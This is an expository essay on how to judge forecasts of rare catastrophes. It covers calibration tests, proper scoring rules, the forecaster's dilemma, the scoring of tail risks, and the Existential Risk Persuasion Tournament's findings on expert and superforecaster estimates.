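Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end date, provided that the test fails a bad forecaster after a finite time and uses only the forecasts actually made. Shmaya showed in 2008 that the result holds even without the finite-time requirement.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass, but the tester needs the forecaster's entire method, including what they would have said if events had gone differently. Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring numbers that no known method can factor efficiently. An ignorant human pundit could not do this, though a forecaster with unlimited computing power could.

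These theorems show what is mathematically possible and are not evidence that real forecasters cheat. They do mean that doing well on a calibration test does not prove that a forecaster understands the events.

### Comparing rival forecasters

A decision-maker can often compare several forecasters instead of testing one alone. The theorems do not apply to this comparison if one forecaster knows the true probabilities and an ignorant rival cannot predict what that forecaster will say. They do apply if the rival knows both the other forecaster's method and how the decision-maker will compare them, because the comparison is then a known test. Foster and Vohra describe two comparisons that work.

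Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given the others' forecasts. Ada fails it when compared with Ben, because outbreaks occurred 40% of the time in the regions where she said 10% and he said 40%.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can be used to identify, within a fixed time, which of two forecasters is informed, essentially by comparing the probability each assigned to what actually happened. Ben's forecasts gave the actual pattern of outbreaks about 16,000 times the probability that Ada's did.

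Both tests assume that somebody knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if nobody does, each forecaster can pass a comparative test with false forecasts, however events turn out. Probably no forecaster of catastrophic risk knows the truth.

The accuracy condition requires only that a forecast be more accurate than the baseline. Foster and Vohra consider proper scores a good way to compare two forecasters but not to validate one alone, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. Ben's score of 0.068 might be excellent or mediocre for outbreaks of this kind, but it is better than Ada's 0.090.

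Even a better score may not reflect independent knowledge. Someone who sees Cleo's forecasts first, and has enough past outcomes to learn from, can say 40% whenever she says 80% and 2.5% whenever she says 5%. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". The copyist gets the same score as Ben and helps Cleo's users without knowing anything about outbreaks. Nobody could beat Ada or Ben this way, because their figures need no correction. A forecaster who beats a calibrated baseline must therefore have added information or been lucky.

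### Measures built for decision-makers

The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, a common measure of calibration, can exaggerate the harm done by miscalibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says 40%, and on 80% of the days when the forecaster says 60%. The average gap is 20 percentage points, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance is at least 50% loses nothing from the miscalibration.

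Hu and Wu instead measure how much a user could gain from relabelling. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If it is low, every user facing such a decision can take the forecasts at face value and lose little. But the possible loss grows in proportion to the stakes. For a ministry whose possible losses run up to $100 billion, a Calibration Decision Loss of 0.01 allows an average loss of up to $1 billion per decision, which is half the expected gain from buying the vaccine stockpile at a 5% chance of a pandemic.

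*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) offers a weaker guarantee. If U-calibration error is low, no user with limited stakes does much worse with the forecasts than with the base rate. A good Brier score alone does not ensure this for every user. Suppose half of all days are wet, and a forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. These forecasts are far too cautious, but they have no U-calibration error because every user does at least as well with them as with the base rate of 50%.

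When the forecaster knows what decisions people will make, a less demanding requirement called decision calibration is enough. According to *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025), it requires users' estimates of what each action would bring them to be right on average over the occasions when they make the same decision. Users then have no reason to wish they had consistently swapped one action for another.

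Other researchers are trying to stop calibration measures from rewarding dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% ten times, and it rained on five of those days. Today the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 10%, but saying 30% would probably add a dry day to that group and bring its share of rainy days closer to 30%. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) describes measures for sets of questions scored together, on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the true probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs measures for forecasts made one after another, on which honest forecasters can expect an error only slightly above the lowest achievable one. The ratio between the two errors approaches 1 as the number of forecasts grows.

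We also need to be able to estimate a measure from past forecasts, and we can't do this for Calibration Decision Loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a forecaster never gives the same probability twice, someone who knows the outcomes can relabel each forecast as 0% or 100% to match what happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then appears to have caused large losses. One solution, cutoff calibration, considers only relabellings that keep the forecasts in the same order. Gopalan and colleagues work out which wider families of relabellings would still allow reliable estimates.

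Bairaktari and colleagues' new measure protects users against every relabelling, but users have to round the forecasts before acting on them, which could be a problem when thresholds are low. In an older measure of this kind, users round down, and the best number of rounding steps is roughly the cube root of the number of past forecasts. With 1,000 past forecasts, that means about ten steps, so a ministry with a 3% threshold would treat both 2% and 5% as 0%. Steps of one percentage point would require about a million past forecasts. The new measure makes better use of the same data, but the ministry would still need steps fine enough to separate 2% from 5%.

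## How much a track record can show about rare events

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many laboratories a 0.1% chance of a dangerous leak in the coming year, but the true chance is 1%. A ministry that relied on these forecasts would underestimate the danger tenfold. Yet after 100 laboratory-years there is a 37% chance that no leak has happened, in which case the forecaster's record would look perfect.

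### How many questions it takes

If an event has probability p on each of n independent questions, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 questions, which would take 299 years for a danger that yields only one question a year.

Banks have the same problem with borrowers who rarely default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* calculates how high the chance of default could be when nobody has defaulted. By the same reasoning, a ministry that has seen no leaks in n laboratory-years can be 95% confident only that the annual chance of a leak per laboratory is below about 3/n.

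A direct comparison with a rival who says 1% needs somewhat fewer questions. Each leak favours the rival by 10 to 1, because the rival gave it ten times the probability. Each year without a leak favours the first forecaster, but only by 0.999 to 0.99. If the rival is right, the logarithm of the odds moves in the rival's favour by an average of

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

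per question. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it takes about 213 questions to reach expected odds of 20 to 1. The actual odds depend on a handful of leaks.

| Leaks in 213 questions | Chance if 1% is right | Chance if 0.1% is right | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 81% | 7 to 1 for 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 1.5 to 1 for 1% |
| 2 | 27% | 2% | 15 to 1 for 1% |
| 3 or more | 36% | 0.1% | about 150 to 1 or more for 1% |

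Even with 213 questions, the odds against the mistaken forecaster have only a 36% chance of reaching 20 to 1. If 0.1% is the right figure, it takes about 445 questions for the expected odds in its favour to reach 20 to 1.

The health ministry's choice between 2% and 5% a decade is no easier to settle. If 5% is right, it would take about 184 independent decades for the expected odds in its favor to reach 20 to 1. It may therefore be impossible to find out whether this forecast meets the accuracy condition. But the ministry's own 2% has no better record, so the lack of proof for 5% is not a reason to prefer 2%.

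### Questions that share a cause

These figures hold only if the questions are independent. If 300 questions instead cover 30 possible epidemics in ten countries each, and each epidemic strikes all ten countries or none, the record contains only 30 independent questions. If each epidemic has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of seeing none is 74%, compared with 5% for 300 independent questions.

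Weaker correlations also matter. If the average correlation between the answers to n questions is ρ, they show as much about how often the events happen as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.05, 300 questions are worth about 19 independent ones, and no number of questions is worth more than 20.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a good record can rest on a few correct guesses, because an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost every question about the same period. It recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that asking essentially the same question twice gives it extra weight in the scores, and suggests weighting each group of related questions equally. This stops large groups from dominating the result, but it adds no new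 evidence.

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that its statistical tests treat questions as independent and may overstate confidence in the rankings. The researchers find the variety of their questions somewhat reassuring, but variety would be less reassuring in a tournament about catastrophes, because a single war or pandemic could change the answers in many fields at once.

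### Small probabilities and the choice of score

If the true chance of a leak is 1%, the expected Brier scores of a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 1% differ by 0.009², or about 0.00008. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between the two probabilities, which is tiny here, while the log score depends on their ratio, which is ten.

This matters most when a tournament mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the two forecasters also predict an election in which each side has a 50% chance. The first says 50% and the rival says 54%. Under the Brier score, the rival's error carries an expected penalty of 0.0016, about 20 times the penalty for the tenfold error about a leak. Under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.0032, less than a quarter of the 0.0141 for the tenfold error.

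The log score also makes it easier to catch the underestimate when all the questions are about leaks. After 213 questions, the rival has the better log score if there has been at least one leak, but the better Brier score only if there have been at least two. If the rival is right, the rival therefore gets the better log score 88% of the time and the better Brier score 63% of the time. But if 0.1% is right, the rival still gets the better log score 19% of the time, and the better Brier score 2% of the time.

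Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, although it rules out something that does happen. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. But a user for whom protection is worth its cost only when the chance is above 1 in 500 would do better with the forecast of zero, because the forecast of 1 in 400 would lead them to protect unnecessarily. Jewson's objection is much stronger for users with very low thresholds.

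One wrong forecast of zero barely changes a forecaster's Brier score but permanently makes their log score minus infinity. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) reports that forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% were "not uncommon" in its data, and that it is hard to justify any one way of adjusting them. If researchers replace each zero with 0.1%, the log score penalty for a wrong one is 6.9. If they use one in a million, the penalty is 13.8. A tournament can avoid arguments about which value to use by setting a minimum forecast in advance.

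One event can erase a forecaster's lead over another, even if the forecaster never gives a probability of zero. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) use a true probability of 0.1% in one example because researchers had estimated a similar chance of a large earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. A 0.1% forecast gets a log score of −6.9 if the earthquake happens, even if 0.1% was exactly right. Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' scores and not choosing between them if the interval includes zero.

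### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were cleared on appeal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how people tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster. If forecasters expect this, their best strategy is to always predict disaster.

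If the ministry judged its outbreak forecasters only on the ten regions that had outbreaks, Cleo would get the best Brier score, 0.21, compared with 0.48 for Ben and 0.81 for Ada, although Ben is the most accurate over all 100 regions. Someone who gave every region a 100% chance of an outbreak would get a perfect score of zero.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each was the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance of the predictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run average, zero. The "extremist" knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. The table shows their average squared errors.

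| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. This happens when noise makes outcomes hard to predict. If the noise is small enough, the perfect forecaster also does best on extreme outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model whose parameters could change over time beat a simpler one, with an average log penalty of 0.83 against 1.04. In the worst tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model seemed better, at 1.63 against 2.02. When they looked only at quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes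 little sense.

Selecting cases by outcome makes even good forecasts look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its forecast was too low. On the days with the highest demand, even a calibrated forecast will usually have been too low. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this bias, for example by checking what happened every time someone gave a pandemic at least a 10% chance.

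A ministry that cares most about extremes could use a proper score that gives them more weight. But Lerch and colleagues found that such a score can also mislead when the record contains few or no extreme events, because it then favours whoever gave them the lowest probability. In general, they found little advantage over the ordinary log score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference in their log scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

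### The far end of the tail

Changing the score cannot help with some questions about extremes. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that, for every proper score and subject to some technical conditions, a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score and still have a much heavier tail than the true distribution.

Their proof mixes a little of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose that, among pandemics that kill more than a million people, the death toll has a tail index, α, of 2. A forecaster reports a mixture of 99% of this distribution and 1% of one with an α of 0.5. The mixture gives every possible toll at least 99% of its true probability, so its expected log score is at most about 0.01 worse. But a mixture has the tail index of its heaviest-tailed part, however small that part is. The forecaster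 therefore puts the chance that such a pandemic kills more than a billion people at about 1 in 3,200, when it is really 1 in a million. With deaths capped at 8 billion, the forecaster's expected toll is about 3.8 million, compared with a true value of 2 million. The expected odds against this forecaster would reach 20 to 1 only after at least 300 such pandemics.

Asking for the tail index α directly does not solve the problem, because Brehmer and Strokorb show that no score makes the true α uniquely the best answer. They note that decision-makers often need less extreme quantities, such as a high percentile, which are easier to score. Forecasters can also give the probability that deaths exceed 100 million, which a proper score can evaluate as usual. But cases are still scarce, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that evaluating rare events can require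 large samples even with a suitable score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a separate check on whether forecasts of extremes are reliable, because ordinary calibration does not always ensure this, but that check also requires some extremes to have happened.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Acting on a warning can make the forecaster look less accurate. Suppose a new poultry strain has a 5% chance of causing an epidemic in people if nobody intervenes, and a 1% chance if the ministry culls infected birds. The ministry culls whenever the forecast is above 3%. Over 100 such strains, a forecaster who says 5% each time prompts 100 culls, and about one epidemic follows. This forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0115. Someone who said 1% for the same strains would have scored a better 0.0099. But if the ministry had relied on those 1% forecasts, it would not have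 culled any birds, and there would have been about five epidemics.

Here the less accurate forecast leads to the better decision. No single number can be right, because any forecast above 3% makes the true chance 1%, and any other forecast makes it 5%. A commenter on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that this requires a sudden jump in the size of the cull. If the cull grew smoothly with the forecast, so that the true chance fell steadily from 5% to 1% as the forecast rose from 0% to 5%, a forecast of about 2.8% would lead to a true chance of about 2.8%.

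The essay recommends conditional forecasts, such as "5% without a cull and 1% with one". These give the ministry what it needs to decide whether to cull, but once it culls, nobody can score the 5%. The ministry could learn how often unculled strains cause epidemics by choosing some strains at random to leave alone, but few governments would take that risk. Strains that it left alone because they looked harmless would be a poor guide to what the culled strains would have done.

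Choosing a better question sometimes avoids the problem. Buying the vaccine stockpile does not change the chance that a pandemic begins, so a forecast of whether one will begin can still be scored fairly. A forecast of the number of deaths could be scored fairly only if the forecaster specified whether the ministry would have the vaccine.

### Extinction and the missing score

Anyone who scores a forecast of human extinction has to be alive to do it, so the only result they can record is that extinction did not happen. In one tournament, experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%. If people are still alive to score those forecasts, the superforecasters will get the better score, even if 6% was the right figure. A forecaster who cared only about the recorded score should say 0%, whatever they believed. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, because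 the scoring leaves out disasters instead of quiet periods.

Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can be scored, but only against the one course of history that happened. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' point that nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. Even if we treat the roughly 80 years since 1945 as an ordinary sample, the absence of a nuclear war favours an annual chance of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 2 to 1. If some nuclear wars would have left nobody to examine the record, our survival is even harder to interpret.

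### Making scarce data go further

Pooling many different rare events saves time. Someone who answers 300 independent questions about 1% risks in one year can build a record that would take three centuries at one question a year. For risks of 0.01%, though, the chance of seeing no events falls below 5% only after about 30,000 questions.

Pooling also assumes that the forecaster is about equally good at all the questions. Suppose half of 300 events have a true chance of 1.9% and the other half 0.1%. A forecaster who gives every event a 1% chance correctly expects three to happen, so the record will probably look calibrated even though every forecast is wrong. Goodwin and Wright note that a broader class of events provides more data. But a good record on factory fires and dam failures is weak evidence of skill at forecasting engineered pandemics.

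Near misses provide more cases that are close to the catastrophe itself. In the ministry's three-step estimate, a strain has a 25% chance of spreading in poultry, then a 40% chance of adapting to people, then a 50% chance of escaping containment. In 100 independent cases, about 25 strains would spread and ten of those would adapt. If five of the ten escaped, a 95% confidence interval for the last step would run from about 19% to 81%. Even if the first two estimates were exactly right, the overall chance could be from 1.9% to 8.1%, so the ministry still wouldn't know whether that chance was above its 3% threshold.

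Scoring forecasters on near misses assumes that we know how near misses relate to catastrophes. A forecaster could predict false alarms of nuclear attack well and still not know how often one would lead to a launch. A rise in reported false alarms could mean that the danger is growing or that operators are reporting them more carefully. The scorers also have to define a near miss before they know how the cases turn out, or they could count only the incidents that favour a particular forecaster.

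Simulated worlds remove the shortage of data. Karger and colleagues propose using them to help forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% and learn to distinguish stable systems from ones that can quickly run out of control. The designer of a simulation can know that an event has a 1% chance, and so can correct someone who says 0.1% without waiting to see whether the event happens. The designer can also run the same world 10,000 times, with and without a policy, to check whether a warning was right even if acting on it prevented the event.

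This assumes that the simulation includes the right causes and that skill in a simulated world carries over to the real one. A forecaster might learn only the designer's habits. Karger and colleagues want the simulations to reflect competing schools of thought, which would reduce this danger, but they concede that a century of research has shown that it is hard to transfer training even between subjects that differ only superficially.

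Simulations are more convincing as tests of scoring methods, because a score that fails on simulated data is unlikely to do better on real events. Serafini and colleagues simulated earthquakes from a known model and tested how well different scores identified it. They also proved that the parimutuel gambling score, used to rank earthquake models, is generally improper, so it can favour a worse model over the one that produced the earthquakes.

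## From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that closed within about two years. Anyone who relies on their forecasts for 2100 is assuming that the same skill works over a horizon about 40 times as long.

That assumption could fail in two ways. Everyone's accuracy might fall as the forecast period gets longer, so that the best short-run forecasters would still be the best people to ask but would know very little. Or long-run questions might need a different skill, in which case choosing forecasters by their short-run records would select the wrong people.

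### How fast accuracy falls

Karger and colleagues expect accuracy to fall towards chance as the horizon lengthens from 2 years to 10 and then 50, though they admit the research is less helpful than they would like. In Tetlock's early tournaments, accuracy fell fastest when "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain most things with one big idea, made five-year forecasts in their own fields. Tetlock blamed slow feedback, arguing that hedgehogs relied more on their theories and less on data when they faced no early risk of embarrassment. Later work by Himmelstein and Budescu suggests that accuracy does not fall at a constant rate. Karger and colleagues assume a steep drop over the first few years and a gentler one after that.

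Scores can also get worse at longer horizons without any loss of skill, because a longer period gives a rare event more chances to happen. If a pandemic has a 0.2% chance of starting each year, a forecaster who always states the base rate expects a Brier score of 0.002 on one-year questions and 0.02 on ten-year ones. A fair measure of decay in accuracy has to compare forecasts with a baseline at each horizon, and the baseline's accuracy may decay too.

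Experts kept their advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation, so expertise does not always fade over time. But Tetlock began his tournaments in 1984, so even his oldest forecasts are only about 40 years old, while a 2022 forecast for 2100 will take 78 years to check.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn whether people with opposing views on existential risk could persuade one another, and whether short-run accuracy was linked to beliefs about the long run. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects related to existential risk.

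*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Members of the merged groups debated the questions again and resubmitted their forecasts.

The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments. For questions about dates after 2030, it asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded the closest predictions without waiting for the outcome.

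A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
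| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The expert figures for each specific cause come from specialists in that field. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war in percentage points. But the ratios between their extinction estimates were similar, with experts giving about eight times the superforecasters' figure for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

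Participants who rated the risk from AI as high tended to do the same for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Since these dangers have little in common technically, part of the disagreement may come from different general views of how fragile civilisation is.

The experts were also an unusual sample, so their medians may not represent the views of experts in general. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the subject.

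Question format is another reason to be careful with such small numbers. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the participants, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

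*The Returns to Science* nonetheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong. Better sources are hard to find, since earlier estimates mostly came from individual writers or from surveys that took respondents far less time than the tournament did.

### Why neither side persuaded the other

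After four months of discussion, in which participants could earn money for good arguments, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically. An expert who respects superforecasters' judgement should treat their 1% estimate as a reason to go below 6%, and a superforecaster who respects experts' knowledge should treat their 6% as a reason to go above 1%.

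The paper's explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it. Someone without any bias who thinks dangerous AI is 20 years away will make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2050. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way.

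Participants had more practical explanations for why discussion had not changed more minds. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the reasoning behind it in the meantime. Another wanted to talk through disagreements in calls instead of exchanging written comments. Others mentioned dropouts, and wondered whether putting people in teams with strong identities had made them stubborn. If these participants are right, a better-designed discussion might have changed more minds.

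The disagreement mattered less when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters in the later survey gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI. A funder with a little extra money could have acted on this advice without deciding which group to believe.

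### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the educated public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

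Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
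| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results all depend on how fast AI was improving. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by only between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate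 on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

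This makes the accuracy condition harder to meet if a ministry's baseline is a trend line. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or figures that change slowly. A rule that assumes nothing will change would also have a good record on catastrophes until the first one happened.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

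The result means that a ministry that wants to follow the people with the best short-run records cannot use those records to choose between high and low estimates of risk, because those people disagree too. A strong correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates would have helped only if the ministry also assumed that skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to eighty. The result does not show that short-run and long-run accuracy are unrelated, because nobody can yet measure long-run accuracy.

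The test could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a measured correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. A score based on 38 questions depends a good deal on luck, which pushes correlations towards zero. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, so there were no large differences in skill to compare.

We can learn more from particular mistakes than from an overall score. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that their median in the survey was 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely) would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the median among experts who answered the survey rose from 2% to 6%.

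Superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, so they have reason to expect this technology sooner than they did. But by their own figures, even certainty that it would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk to only 1%. They disagree with the experts mostly about what happens after it arrives, and scores on mathematics tests can't settle that.

More questions will close in 2030, but those about catastrophe itself will provide almost no evidence of which group forecasts better. Experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. If none occurs, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by about a third of one percent. A more useful question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour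 the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### Predicting other forecasters

For distant dates, the tournament uses reciprocal scoring, which compares forecasts with other people's forecasts because the outcome isn't yet known. In the basic version, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. If one team's median chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 is 4%, a member of the other team who predicted 5% scores better than one who predicted 20%, and both learn their scores within days.

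People could do well on such a test without thinking about pandemics at all. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. Serious modelling gives 500 million, a quick search gives 100 million, and writing down zero takes no effort. If all three give the same answer, whether it is zero, 100 million or 500 million, they all win, and none of them gains by changing their answer.

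Karger and colleagues' solution is to persuade the players that at least one of them, say Anna, will do the careful work whatever the others do, and that everyone who does the work will arrive at the same answer. The others can then match Anna only by doing the work themselves, so 500 million is the only stable result.

The tournament casts doubt on the second assumption. Superforecasters and experts worked on the same questions for months without agreeing. A forecaster in that position has to guess what the other group believes, and knowing that group's habits may help more with this than knowing about pandemics.

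The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from a randomised experiment by members of the same research team. People rewarded for predicting other forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded with Brier scores. The experiment had to use questions with known answers, so it shows that the incentive works in the short run. Karger and colleagues would trust such measures only to the extent that they reduce random variation or bias in forecasts, or predict things that researchers can check. They propose "shadowing", or pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, so that researchers can eventually compare both sets of scores.

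In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among experts in the top fifth, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that group contained only five people.

If a high reciprocal score is a sign of good long-run judgement, superforecasters' higher scores are a reason to prefer their lower figures. But Hadshar points out that they scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts, so they may simply have known each other's views.

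Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 5% but every careful forecaster believes it is 1%. Someone who predicts that the others will say 1% gets a perfect score. Finding the flaw in the others' reasoning earns no credit, and a forecaster who expects them to have found it too loses points. The method therefore does little to identify the forecasters with the most added information, whom a ministry with a poor baseline most needs.

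### Early events that would change the estimate

A conditional tree links a distant question to events that people can check sooner. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a pandemic at 11% if a strain spreads between mammals next year and at 1% if it does not. If the chance of that spread is 10%, the forecaster's overall estimate is 2%, and next year's news will move it up or down.

A question is good if its answer is likely to change the estimate, so questions about dramatic events are not always good ones. In this example, the average change is 1.8 percentage points. If another event would raise the estimate to 50% but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average change would be only about 0.1 points, because the event almost certainly won't happen and learning that it didn't would barely change the estimate.

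For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change the interviewee's estimate, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters gave the probability of each event and said how either outcome would affect their estimate of extinction. The researchers used these responses to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much the forecasters expected to change their minds.

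They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular ones about AI from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions closing by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those closing between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The best new question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and be met with an ineffective response. It provided 6.3% of the maximum possible information about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The new questions are much better than the old ones, but even the best leaves most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

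The results are based on a few people's quick guesses about their own future beliefs. The eight raters were mostly sceptical about the danger, while the experts were very worried about it, so the study cannot separate the effects of forecasting skill and prior opinion. The interviews also took a lot of work.

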